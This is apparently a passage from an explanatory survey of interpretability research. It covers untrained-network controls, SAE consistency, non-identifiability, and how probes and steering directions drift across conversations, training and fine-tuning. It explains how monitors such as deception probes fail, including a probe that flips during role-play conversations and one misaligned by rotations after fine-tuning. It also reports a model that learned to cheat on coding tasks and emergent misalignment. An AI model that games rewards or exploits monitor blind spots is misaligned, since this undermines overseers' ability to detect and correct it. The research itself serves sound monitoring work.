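Some language models do have loops in their computation. Jonas Geiping, Sean McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped transformer with 3.5 billion weights, in which one block of layers repeats. The loop starts from random numbers, and the model feeds in its representation of the text at every pass. A one-number version would be:

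new *x* = 0.5*x* + input

Wherever *x* starts, it settles at 2 with an input of 1 and at 6 with an input of 3. Unlike the fixed point in the first example, this one depends on the input, so it carries information. But if the input is set to zero, *x* fades to zero too. The loop holds the state only while the input continues, which is not enough for ignition.

Geiping and colleagues found that the activations at many tokens converge to a fixed point. At others, including some numbers in math problems, they move in orbits, and at a few they drift steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states.

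If a state has settled, a probe fitted after 32 passes should still work after 64. If the state orbits, the reading depends on when in the cycle someone takes it, and if it drifts, a fixed threshold will eventually be wrong. Settling would therefore make readings more stable, but only for some tokens, and anyone using the probe would have to check which.

Other models loop from the last layer back to the first. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Shibo Hao, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used the final vector at one position as the next input, without converting it to a token. This removes both the 17-bit limit and the written record, but the researchers could still read some of the content. In one problem, the model had to work out how far someone runs in a week by doing 3 sprints of 60 meters, 3 times a week. When the researchers converted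 the first of these vectors into token scores, the top candidates included 180 and 9, the results of 3 × 60 and 3 × 3. Either is a sensible first step, and the vector seemed to keep both open, which a single written token couldn't have done.

The model that Geiping and colleagues built has proved harder to interpret. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Wenquan Lu, Yuechuan Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked the intermediate and final answers to arithmetic problems through its loops and found only limited evidence of readable steps. How interpretable an activation looked depended heavily on its layer within the repeated block and the tool used to decode it. A loop can return a state to the same place on every pass without making it easier to tell what the state represents. This could soon be a practical problem for monitoring if reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer are right.

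## Whether the structure is learned or supplied by the reading tool

Much of the evidence about what trained networks contain comes from readings, which depend on the input text and the fitted tool as well as the network. Text has structure before any network processes it, and a tool with enough adjustable parameters can find a pattern in almost anything. A convincing reading might therefore reveal very little about what the network learned.

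### Running the tool on an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond. The analysis tested so many small regions that some would seem to respond by chance, and it didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and recommends running the whole procedure on a system that can't contain what the procedure is supposed to find. Researchers can easily do this with a neural network by keeping the architecture, replacing the trained weights with random numbers, and refitting the same tool.

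The paper tries this on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did better than chance at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain grammatical information. A probe that can identify a word can often guess its part of speech, because many words are nearly always nouns, and even random layers preserve enough information about the word for that.

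A test on geography separates the contributions of the network's parts more clearly. In Pythia 160M, a small open language model, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from the activations their names produced. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The lookup table that turns tokens into vectors scored about 0.45 on its own. When the table was kept and the layers were randomized, the score fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers beat the randomized ones by a modest but statistically clear margin. Most of the score came from the table, so comparing the trained layers only with guessing would have wrongly credited them with all of it.

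Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They fitted SAEs to trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to three untrained versions of each. The first had random weights throughout, the second kept only the trained lookup table and unembedding, and the third was the model before its first training step. As a further control, they replaced each token's vector in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so that two occurrences of "dog" had unrelated vectors.

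They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model generated a description of each feature from the passages that activated it most. Using only this description, a language model then classified whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature. The scores for trained and random networks largely overlapped, especially in the larger models, while the noise control scored near chance. A good score therefore shows that a feature responds consistently to something in the text, which can happen even in an untrained network.

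The features themselves suggest why. In the random networks, many responded to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". These features are very easy to describe, and they need no training because a random network still treats the same token in a similar way each time. Random layers also tend to preserve whatever order the input has. Suppose a token's vector *x* is a sum of a few items from a dictionary *D*, in amounts *z*. If a layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, then:

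*x* = *Dz*

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The dictionary has changed from *D* to *WD*, but the amounts are the same, so an SAE can still find a few active items. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, but in small experiments, random networks with such steps also seemed to preserve this structure, or even sharpen it.

The trained models' features did differ from the random models' features, but the average scores hid this. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how many different tokens a feature responds to. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to ideas rather than words. In random models, it tended to stay low. Only the trained models had features that responded to a wide range of tokens and still had accurate descriptions,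 so a fairer test would look for these features and ignore those that detect single words.

The control may matter less for other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because a rare concept usually comes with a rare word, while a chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, may have no equivalent marker.

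Tigges and colleagues' descriptions of neurons predicted well whether a neuron would fire, but a description of a single-word detector in a random network might do as well. Their better evidence for readable neurons is that predicted activations repaired most of the damage from ablating a neuron. In a random network there would be nothing to repair, because it already predicts text so badly.

### Fitting the tool twice

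An SAE also starts with random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted SAEs to the same activations in the same order and changed only these starting weights. They then paired the items in two dictionaries to maximize overall cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. Each item has one direction that the SAE uses to detect it and another that the SAE adds when rebuilding the activation. An item counted as shared if both directions matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

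Two SAE dictionaries of about 32,000 items each, fitted to Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their items. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 items, the overlap was 30%. Across nine SAEs fitted to the Pythia model, about 35% of the items in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared items were hard to describe, but others had accurate descriptions, including an item for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

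An item that appears in only one dictionary may still be valid, because a dictionary has limited room and there may be several useful ways to divide the same activations. But a single dictionary is clearly an incomplete list of what the network represents. A safety team that searches one dictionary for deception and finds nothing might find it in another.

Agreement between fits also fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. An older type of SAE, which penalizes the total amount of activity, agreed more between fits than the TopK type, which uses a fixed number of items for each activation. Earlier studies with smaller dictionaries of the older type had found more than 90% of items in common. The network stayed the same when the settings changed, so at least some of the disagreement must come from the tool.

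Agreement doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is right, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally look respectable, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. TopK did best, finding 43%, although it had agreed less between fits in Paulo and Belrose's tests.

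Korznikov and colleagues also reversed the random-weight control, randomizing the tool instead of the network. Using activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, they kept every dictionary direction close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how well descriptions predicted their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

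That sounds devastating, but the restricted directions had more room to learn than "close to random" suggests. A direction that stays within the limit can still be:

direction = 0.8 × random part + 0.6 × learned part

Each activation vector has 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a learned part of 0.6 is large. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation that one type of SAE accounted for fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores for another fell to around 0.6. Training the dictionary therefore improves the scores, but part of the performance on the usual tests comes simply from having 73,728 items to choose from.

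### Several explanations for one network

A tool's answer could be the same every time and still be an arbitrary pick among answers that fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data can't determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough that they could enumerate the possible explanations.

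One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler steps, including:

either but not both: (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)

one without the other: (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

These agree on all four possible inputs but have different intermediate steps. A mechanistic explanation should identify which steps the network performs and which neurons perform them.

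The researchers first removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of six hidden neurons.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched the steps. Neurons match a step if moving their activations from one run to another always affects the network's output as the algorithm predicts. For example, suppose an algorithm computes "either but not both" using the steps "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*". With inputs 1 and 0, the first step gives 1, the second gives 0, and the output is 1. Replacing only the second step's value with the one it would have for inputs 1 and 1 should change the output to 0. Both algorithms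 passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

How far this carries over to language models is uncertain. XOR has only four inputs, which give few chances to tell explanations apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which should rule out many explanations, but it also has far more parts. The researchers couldn't search a large network exhaustively, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s.

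A pragmatic response is that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts and controls behavior. This is reasonable for a monitoring tool as long as rival explanations make the same predictions in the situations the tool will face. But explanations that fit all the old data may make different predictions in new situations. More varied interventions can help choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a small system with two redundant pathways, where simplicity can't single out one explanation but intervening on individual components can.

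### Testing a reading by editing it

The best-known evidence that a reading can capture learned structure comes from the Othello network mentioned earlier. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 2% of the time on the trained network and about 26% of the time on a network with random weights.

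The researchers also edited the activations until the probes indicated a different board. The network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. This happened even with boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have memorized the right moves for them.

A weakness of this work was that the probes were small neural networks, which might have computed part of the board state themselves. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. They could also change the network's predicted moves by adding a direction to its activations. The later finding that the network updates its board representation with many local rules doesn't weaken the evidence that it uses that representation.

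The switch to a linear probe matters because interventions can mislead too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm, and interventions will then appear to confirm the match. They tested this on sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". Language models with random weights can't do this task, but with a flexible map, their outputs changed as the algorithm predicted in 100% of interventions.

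This is possible because even an untrained network gives different inputs different activations. The map can use them to identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and insert whichever activation produces the required output. In effect, the map solves the task and the network only supplies the activations.

Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but then the test could miss anything a network represents in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. They found that a perfect match required less complicated maps as training progressed, which suggests comparing how flexible a map must be to match the trained network and the untrained one. The edits to Claude's J-space leave little room for the reading tool to supply the structure, because they only swap the amounts of two fixed directions.

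### Two newer criteria

If many explanations fit one network, it may be easier to find out whether two networks share an explanation than to identify it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, published a criterion for this in March. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network. After *n* rounds, with one comparison for each network per round, the score is:

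congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

Here *s* is the number of comparisons in which the variant was closer. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer about half the time, so *s* is close to *n* and the score is close to 1. If the variant is always closer, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six solutions, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorter and one counter averaged 0.01. On the John and Mary task, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

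If this holds up, someone could study a small model and apply the findings to a larger one with the same interpretation. But making the variants requires knowing which parts of a network matter for the task, and in Méloux and colleagues' networks, many different selections of parts worked equally well. A high score also doesn't show what the shared interpretation is.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, instead try to settle which units a reading should use. A representational atom is a direction that helps rebuild activations in small combinations and stays distinguishable from other atoms. The researchers score a set of atoms for fidelity, which is how well it rebuilds the activations, and for stability, which is how far the atoms and their combinations remain distinguishable. If an activation uses at most *K* atoms, its combination is unique as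 long as the largest overlap between any two atoms, μ, satisfies:

μ < 1/(2*K* − 1)

The overlap must be below 0.2 with three active atoms and below about 0.01 with 50. A stability of 98 means roughly that the condition holds if one ignores the worst 2% of cases.

A new type of SAE, with separate thresholds for positive and negative activity, averaged above 98 for stability and between 85 and 98 for fidelity across eight combinations of model and data. TopK SAEs usually had good fidelity, but their stability was around 40 to 50. The formula may explain some of that gap, since TopK SAEs had to use 50 atoms every time, a very strict limit. More stable atoms also tended to have clearer meanings.

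"Stability" here means that an activation can be written in only one way with a given dictionary. A second fit could produce a different dictionary that is just as stable. Neither score measures the difference between a trained network and an untrained one. When Hu and colleagues compared their atoms with HowNet, in which experts break concepts down into elementary meanings, only a few atoms matched a whole elementary meaning. Most meanings were spread over several atoms in different layers.

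### When the order dissolves

Physics offers a stricter test than language because a reading can be compared with known equations. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (June 2026), Rosenfeld and Sonnewald fitted an SAE with 22,528 features to the middle of Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights that predicts how fluids and similar materials move. They chose a simple case, shear flow, in which neighboring layers of fluid slide past each other and can roll up into whirls.

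To find features worth examining, the researchers ranked them by how closely their total activation followed the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is rotating. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85. By shuffling the enstrophy values, the researchers estimated that a correlation above 0.30 was unlikely to be chance, but about 10% of features passed that threshold. It was probably too low. Enstrophy changes smoothly over time, as many features presumably do, and two smooth curves often correlate by chance. Shuffling removes the smoothness, which makes chance correlations look rarer than they are.

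In a comparison of two simulations with different physical settings, all ten of the top features appeared in very similar places at time step 15, and one of them followed the same columns of fluid in both. By steps 40, 60 and 80, most of this correspondence had gone, and similar whirls no longer reliably activated the same features. The early match might mostly reflect how alike the two inputs were, because the fluid is still arranged in simple columns at step 15. Looking only at that step could therefore give an exaggerated impression of learned physics.

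Rosenfeld and Sonnewald suggest that Walrus may smooth away detail in the flow, or may spread its representation over many weakly active features. They can't rule out that the SAE, the choice of layer or the ranking produced the patterns. They report neither an untrained control nor a second SAE fit. An untrained Walrus would show whether the match at step 15 required any training, and a second SAE would show whether the later breakdown depends on how the first one happened to divide the activations. Walrus's weights were the same at every step, so the breakdown didn't come from the SAE going out of date as the network changed.

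### The minimum a reading must pass

These results suggest three tests that a reading should pass before anyone treats it as evidence of what a network learned.

The first is an untrained control. The researcher fits the same tool to *B* networks with random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the resulting probability as:

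*p* = (1 + number that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. The check is practical even for large models because it requires no retraining. Which parts to randomize depends on the claim. A test of whether the layers learned geography, for example, should keep the trained lookup table.

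The second test is to fit the dictionary again from a new random start, preferably with new examples. A safety team doesn't need the whole dictionary to recur, only the features it plans to rely on.

The third is an intervention that uses a map too simple to solve the task itself. The researcher should also run it on the untrained network, because Sutter and colleagues showed that an untrained network can give a perfect result.

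The Othello board result does well on all three tests, if the later linear probes count as a repeat fit. The researchers also knew the true position after every move. Nobody has an equivalent record of when a language model intends to deceive, so a probe for deception could pass all three tests and still detect something else.

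## How long a reading stays valid

A reading that passes these tests has passed them on one model and one collection of text. Someone who relies on it later will probably use different text, and perhaps a newer version of the model. How well the reading holds up depends on which of these has changed.

### One neuron, several datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, that what a neuron seems to detect can depend on the text used to study it. They ran large collections of sentences through BERT, the older language model later used in the untrained controls, and looked at the ten that activated a given neuron most strongly. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about what various songs meant, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. Among Wikipedia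 passages, the top sentences for the same neuron began with dates. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But the rate for random directions was about the same as for neurons, at 82%.

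This is probably because each dataset occupies its own region of activation space and BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction then tend to be near each other, so they resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Some patterns held in more than one dataset. In the novels, 27% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

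BERT's weights stayed the same throughout, so the description "song titles" was too narrow from the start. A single dataset couldn't reveal this. The problem is fairly easy to avoid, since anyone can test a description on several kinds of text before relying on it.

### Within a conversation

Conversations are harder to deal with because the context builds up while someone is using the reading. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They prepared yes/no questions, recorded the model's activations as it processed "Yes" or "No" as the answer, and fitted a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. They then put a conversation in front of new questions and calculated a margin:

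margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

If the probe scores the true answer 2 and the false one −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, the question subtracts 3, and the probe now rates the false answer as the true one.

In this swap, the margin turned negative after a user announced that it was opposite day and the model's turns contained a couple of wrong answers. The probe might just have learned which answer the model considered appropriate, so the researchers refitted it with opposite-day examples included. They then replayed two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but turned negative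 for questions about the subject of the conversation.

The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly, counting a denial of consciousness as correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not applicable |
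| Chakras | 78% | Not applicable | 0% |

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the probe as a lie detector, because it failed on the subject where the model had started to give false answers. A routine check with general questions would have found almost nothing wrong.

The model seems to be taking on a role. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped back and forth with the side the model was playing. Stories clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect. When a user asked the model to review its claims about chakras and it criticized them, the readings moved partway back. The effect occurred even when the model hadn't written the conversation itself. It was weaker in a 12-billion-weight version of Gemma and mostly absent in a 4-billion-weight one, so it may not go away as models improve.

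Steering also degraded, though less consistently. One direction pushed the model toward "yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but toward "no" on chakra questions after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, its effect was much the same before and after.

Moving the threshold or reversing the direction can't repair such a probe, because the old direction is still right for general questions while its opposite is right for chakra questions, in the same model at the same moment. Fitting a probe partly on conversations like these might produce a direction that works for both, if there is one.

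Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and they took their main readings after the answer, so those readings can't show what caused it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also found evidence on the other side in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They told Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, then checked how a truth probe scored false claims the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. The model took on the character's identity in every response, yet the probe scored these claims much like other falsehoods.

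It isn't clear why the results differ. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the claims in the user's message, but got similar results when they put them in the model's own message. Perhaps a role that builds up over many turns has more effect than an instruction to play Darwin, or perhaps claims about the model itself are easier to shift than claims about light. Neither paper separates these possibilities.

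A change in formatting alone can make a probe fail. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a probe to plain statements and tested it on statements in a chat format. At layers 24 to 30 of Llama, it did no better than chance at ranking a true statement above a false one, although at layer 56 it ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

### What a turn costs

The weights were fixed in all these cases. If training resumes, the direction that represents a concept can change, but a probe fitted earlier will still use the old direction.

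An idealized example shows what this costs. Suppose the activations with a concept and those without it form two round clouds. The noise is the same in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and the centers are 3 apart. A probe that points along the line between the centers picks up the whole separation. If training turns that line by an angle θ and the probe stays where it was, the probe picks up only:

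separation = 3 × cos θ

The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so a 60-degree turn halves the separation to 1.5. The noise along the probe's direction is still 1, because it is the same in every direction. The chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it is:

chance = Φ(separation / √2)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its center. The √2 appears because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score. The chance falls from Φ(2.12), or about 98%, before the turn to Φ(1.06), or about 86%, afterward.

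That assumes someone only compares examples with each other, but a monitor usually compares each example with a fixed threshold. If the cloud without the concept is centered at 0, the natural threshold is 1.5, which catches 93% of the examples with the concept and raises a false alarm on 7% of the others. After the turn, the examples with the concept are centered at the threshold, so the monitor misses half of them. The false alarm rate stays at 7%, so a team that tracks only false alarms would not notice the change.

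Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would catch 77%, but with 23% false alarms. Refitting the direction would restore the original 93% caught and 7% false alarms.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same angle could do more damage than this or almost none.

### While training continues

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed the directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. At 17 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), they had the model write text with and without each trait and took the difference between the average activations.

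Usable directions existed after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherently. Humor was an exception and had barely emerged by the end. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones. Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, though later ones had more effect. Results were similar in a second open model, Apertus-8B, except that all but the later directions for the evil trait had almost no effect on the chat version.

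Steering can tolerate a turn like this better than probing can. A push along the old direction moves the activation 0.3 times as far along the new one, and a stronger push can partly compensate. Multiplying a probe's scores doesn't help, because it multiplies the noise too. In the idealized example, a probe left at this angle would rank only about 74% of pairs correctly.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a common sequence in which features for particular words and other surface patterns form first and more abstract ones form later. After a feature's meaning has settled, its direction keeps drifting for a while before stabilizing. Similarly, *Capsule Lens* (2026) reports that the directions for visual concepts in CLIP, a model that links images and text, turned during training at all five depths examined.

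*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a feature's meaning can settle before its direction does. The researchers fitted SAEs to two small Pythia models at seven checkpoints and matched features by what activated them, regardless of direction. The rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold during the first 1% of training. In each model, about 50 features persisted through most of the later checkpoints. In the smaller model, 37 of the 51 persistent features already existed at step 1,000 of 143,000, when the model still predicted text badly. Those 37 already responded to nearly the same inputs as they did at the end of training, but their directions were almost completely different from their final ones.

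Stecher and colleagues then tested how much the later turning mattered. Removing all 51 features from the finished model raised its loss, or prediction error, by 0.90 nats from a base of roughly 3. Keeping the features but restoring their directions from step 1,000 raised it by 0.96, so the old directions were about as bad for the finished model as having no features at all.

Some of this apparent change may come from the SAEs. The researchers fitted a separate SAE at each checkpoint, and Paulo and Belrose found that even repeat fits to a single model differ. The next SAE may have missed a feature that seems to disappear, and some of the turning may come from differences between fits.

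A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses one to follow changes in the unembedding. Each feature keeps the same place in the dictionary but has a separate direction for each checkpoint, so it can turn, grow or fade without anyone having to guess which later feature it corresponds to. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares the lengths of a feature's directions at two checkpoints on a scale from 0, for a feature that exists only at the first, to 1, for one that exists only at the second.

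### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, so a probe fitted to the original model might still work afterward. Sturgeon and colleagues refitted their truth probe after several kinds of fine-tuning and compared the new direction with the old one. In one kind, the model was trained on 300 answers written in character as a historical figure. In another, it was trained on a narrow set of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and began to misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment.

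The last column of the table applies the idealized example to each angle, so those figures are illustrations rather than measurements.

| Fine-tuning | Model | Cosine with the old direction | Angle | Pairs ranked correctly in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical character | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 14° | 98% |
| Emergent misalignment | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 55° | 89% |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen 3 8B | 0.49 | 61° | 85% |
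| Emergent misalignment | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.35 | 70° | 77% |

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the two figures come from different layers of Llama, the 0.97 from layer 30 and the 0.58 from layer 56. At layer 56, the average for historical characters was 0.82. It was only 0.40 after a more thorough procedure called Open Character Training, which also trains the model to describe itself as the character.

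In the misaligned models, this mattered surprisingly little to someone still using the old probe. The main finding there was that false claims, especially denials of historical atrocities, had moved toward the region of true statements, and the old probe showed this shift at least as strongly as the refitted one. A fitted probe's direction depends on the noise as well as the concept, so refitting can change it a lot without the old direction becoming useless.

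After Open Character Training, the refitted probe indicated that Llama had come to treat modern facts as less true if the character's era would have rejected them. The old probe missed this change, even though the model had become 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts. It did detect the matching rise in the character's false beliefs. A team therefore can't tell from the angle alone which of its old readings still work.

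The distinction between true and false statements remained even after the largest rotations. Probes refitted to the misaligned models ranked true statements above false ones 96–99% of the time, so at most the old probe's direction was out of date.

Post-training, the process that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also change what a reading means. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a finished Claude model with the base model it came from by applying the Jacobian lens to both. The finished model's early warning about a dangerous dose was part of a wider pattern. In nine prompts, a user mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help. The two models' replies were similarly sympathetic, but before the reply began, words such as "sorry" and "grief" were more prominent in the finished model's readings.

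The finished model's J-space also contained apparent comments on its own behavior. When it played a character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared at the start of its turn. Neither word ever ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. In another test, the researchers asked both models not to think about something while copying a sentence. The forbidden concept appeared in both models. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of the finished model's trials, compared with 30% of the base model's.

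Someone who had learned to read the base model could easily misinterpret these words. A word that appears during the user's message mostly describes the message in the base model, but in the finished model it may be the assistant's reaction. "Grief" might mean that the text is about grief or that the model is preparing to express sympathy, and recalculating the lens wouldn't show which.

Comparing versions of a model can still be useful. *Verbalizable Representations* also follows a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, comparing its readings on 40 ordinary coding requests at different stages of training. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent from the original model's readings at the start of a reply. They appeared after the model trained on documents describing ways to cheat, became more frequent after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and declined after safety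 training. Safety training also reduced the misbehavior without fully removing it, so the readings and the behavior at least moved in the same direction.

### Following structure that moves

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, which they call representational drift. In 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported on mice that had learned to run through a virtual maze. Over several weeks, many neurons in their parietal cortex began to fire at a different point in the maze or stopped responding to the maze, although the mice performed as well as before.

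This matters for brain-computer interfaces, which let someone move a cursor by thinking about it. They rely on a decoder that, like a probe, turns recorded activity into a prediction, in this case of the intended movement. Decoders often need recalibrating, partly because neurons change and partly because the electrodes shift and pick up different cells. In 2020, Juan Gallego and colleagues examined recordings from monkeys that had made the same kinds of reach for up to two years. The individual neurons in the recordings changed, but the pattern across the population stayed much the same once the researchers aligned the recordings from different days. A decoder from one day could then predict movements on another.

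Something similar may work for neural networks, because much of a transformer's coordinate system is arbitrary. Suppose every component that writes to the residual stream applied the same rotation to its output, and every component that reads from it first undid that rotation. With some adjustments for rescaling steps, the network would produce exactly the same text, but every old probe would point the wrong way.

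In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether a rotation of this kind accounts for drift during training. He carried an SAE dictionary between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-70m and measured how much of the variation in the activations it could reconstruct. Without rotation, the dictionary scored −0.86, where always guessing the average would score 0. After a single rotation, it scored 0.73.

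To find such a rotation, a researcher runs the same text through both versions, pairs up the activations, and chooses the rotation *R* that brings the pairs closest together:

choose *R* to minimize the sum of |h(old) − *R* × h(new)|²

If a model's activations have rotated, a researcher can rotate them back without labels and keep using the old probe. For example, a quarter turn takes the activation (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the output of a probe that reads the first number falls from 2 to 0. If the researcher first turns the new activation back, the probe outputs 2 again.

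McCann is an independent researcher, and the language models in the experiments are tiny. The recovery was also incomplete. Rotated dictionaries scored from 0.85 to 0.99 between separately trained Pythia models. The lower score within one training run therefore suggests that training had changed more than the coordinates. That would not be surprising, because the model at step 3,000 had completed only about 2% of its training.

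A reader therefore doesn't need the directions to stay fixed, as long as the structure survives and the reader can find it again. Finding it again is easier in networks than in brains, because researchers can run exactly the same input through the old and new versions of a network. The Jacobian lens requires only ordinary text and the model's weights, so a team can recalculate it for every release.

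However, realignment can miss a change to a single concept. Ordinary text is mostly not about deception, so a rotation fitted to it would barely change if fine-tuning had moved only the representation of deception. The realigned probe would still point in deception's old direction. Finding the new direction would take fresh labeled examples of deception, which are much harder to collect than ordinary text.

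The practical safeguard is to rerun the probe on a set of labeled examples whenever the model changes. The examples should resemble the situations in which the team will rely on the probe, including long conversations on the subjects that matter, because general questions would have missed the failures that Lampinen and colleagues found.

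## Whether internal organization recovers after disturbance

Refitting a probe or rotating activations back is repair from outside the network. In a network with self-restoring organization, the network's own processes would do some of that repair. The direct test is to disturb something inside the network and measure how much of it recovers.

### Measuring recovery

A simple measure compares the deviation that remains with the deviation the disturbance caused:

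recovery = 1 − (remaining deviation / initial deviation)
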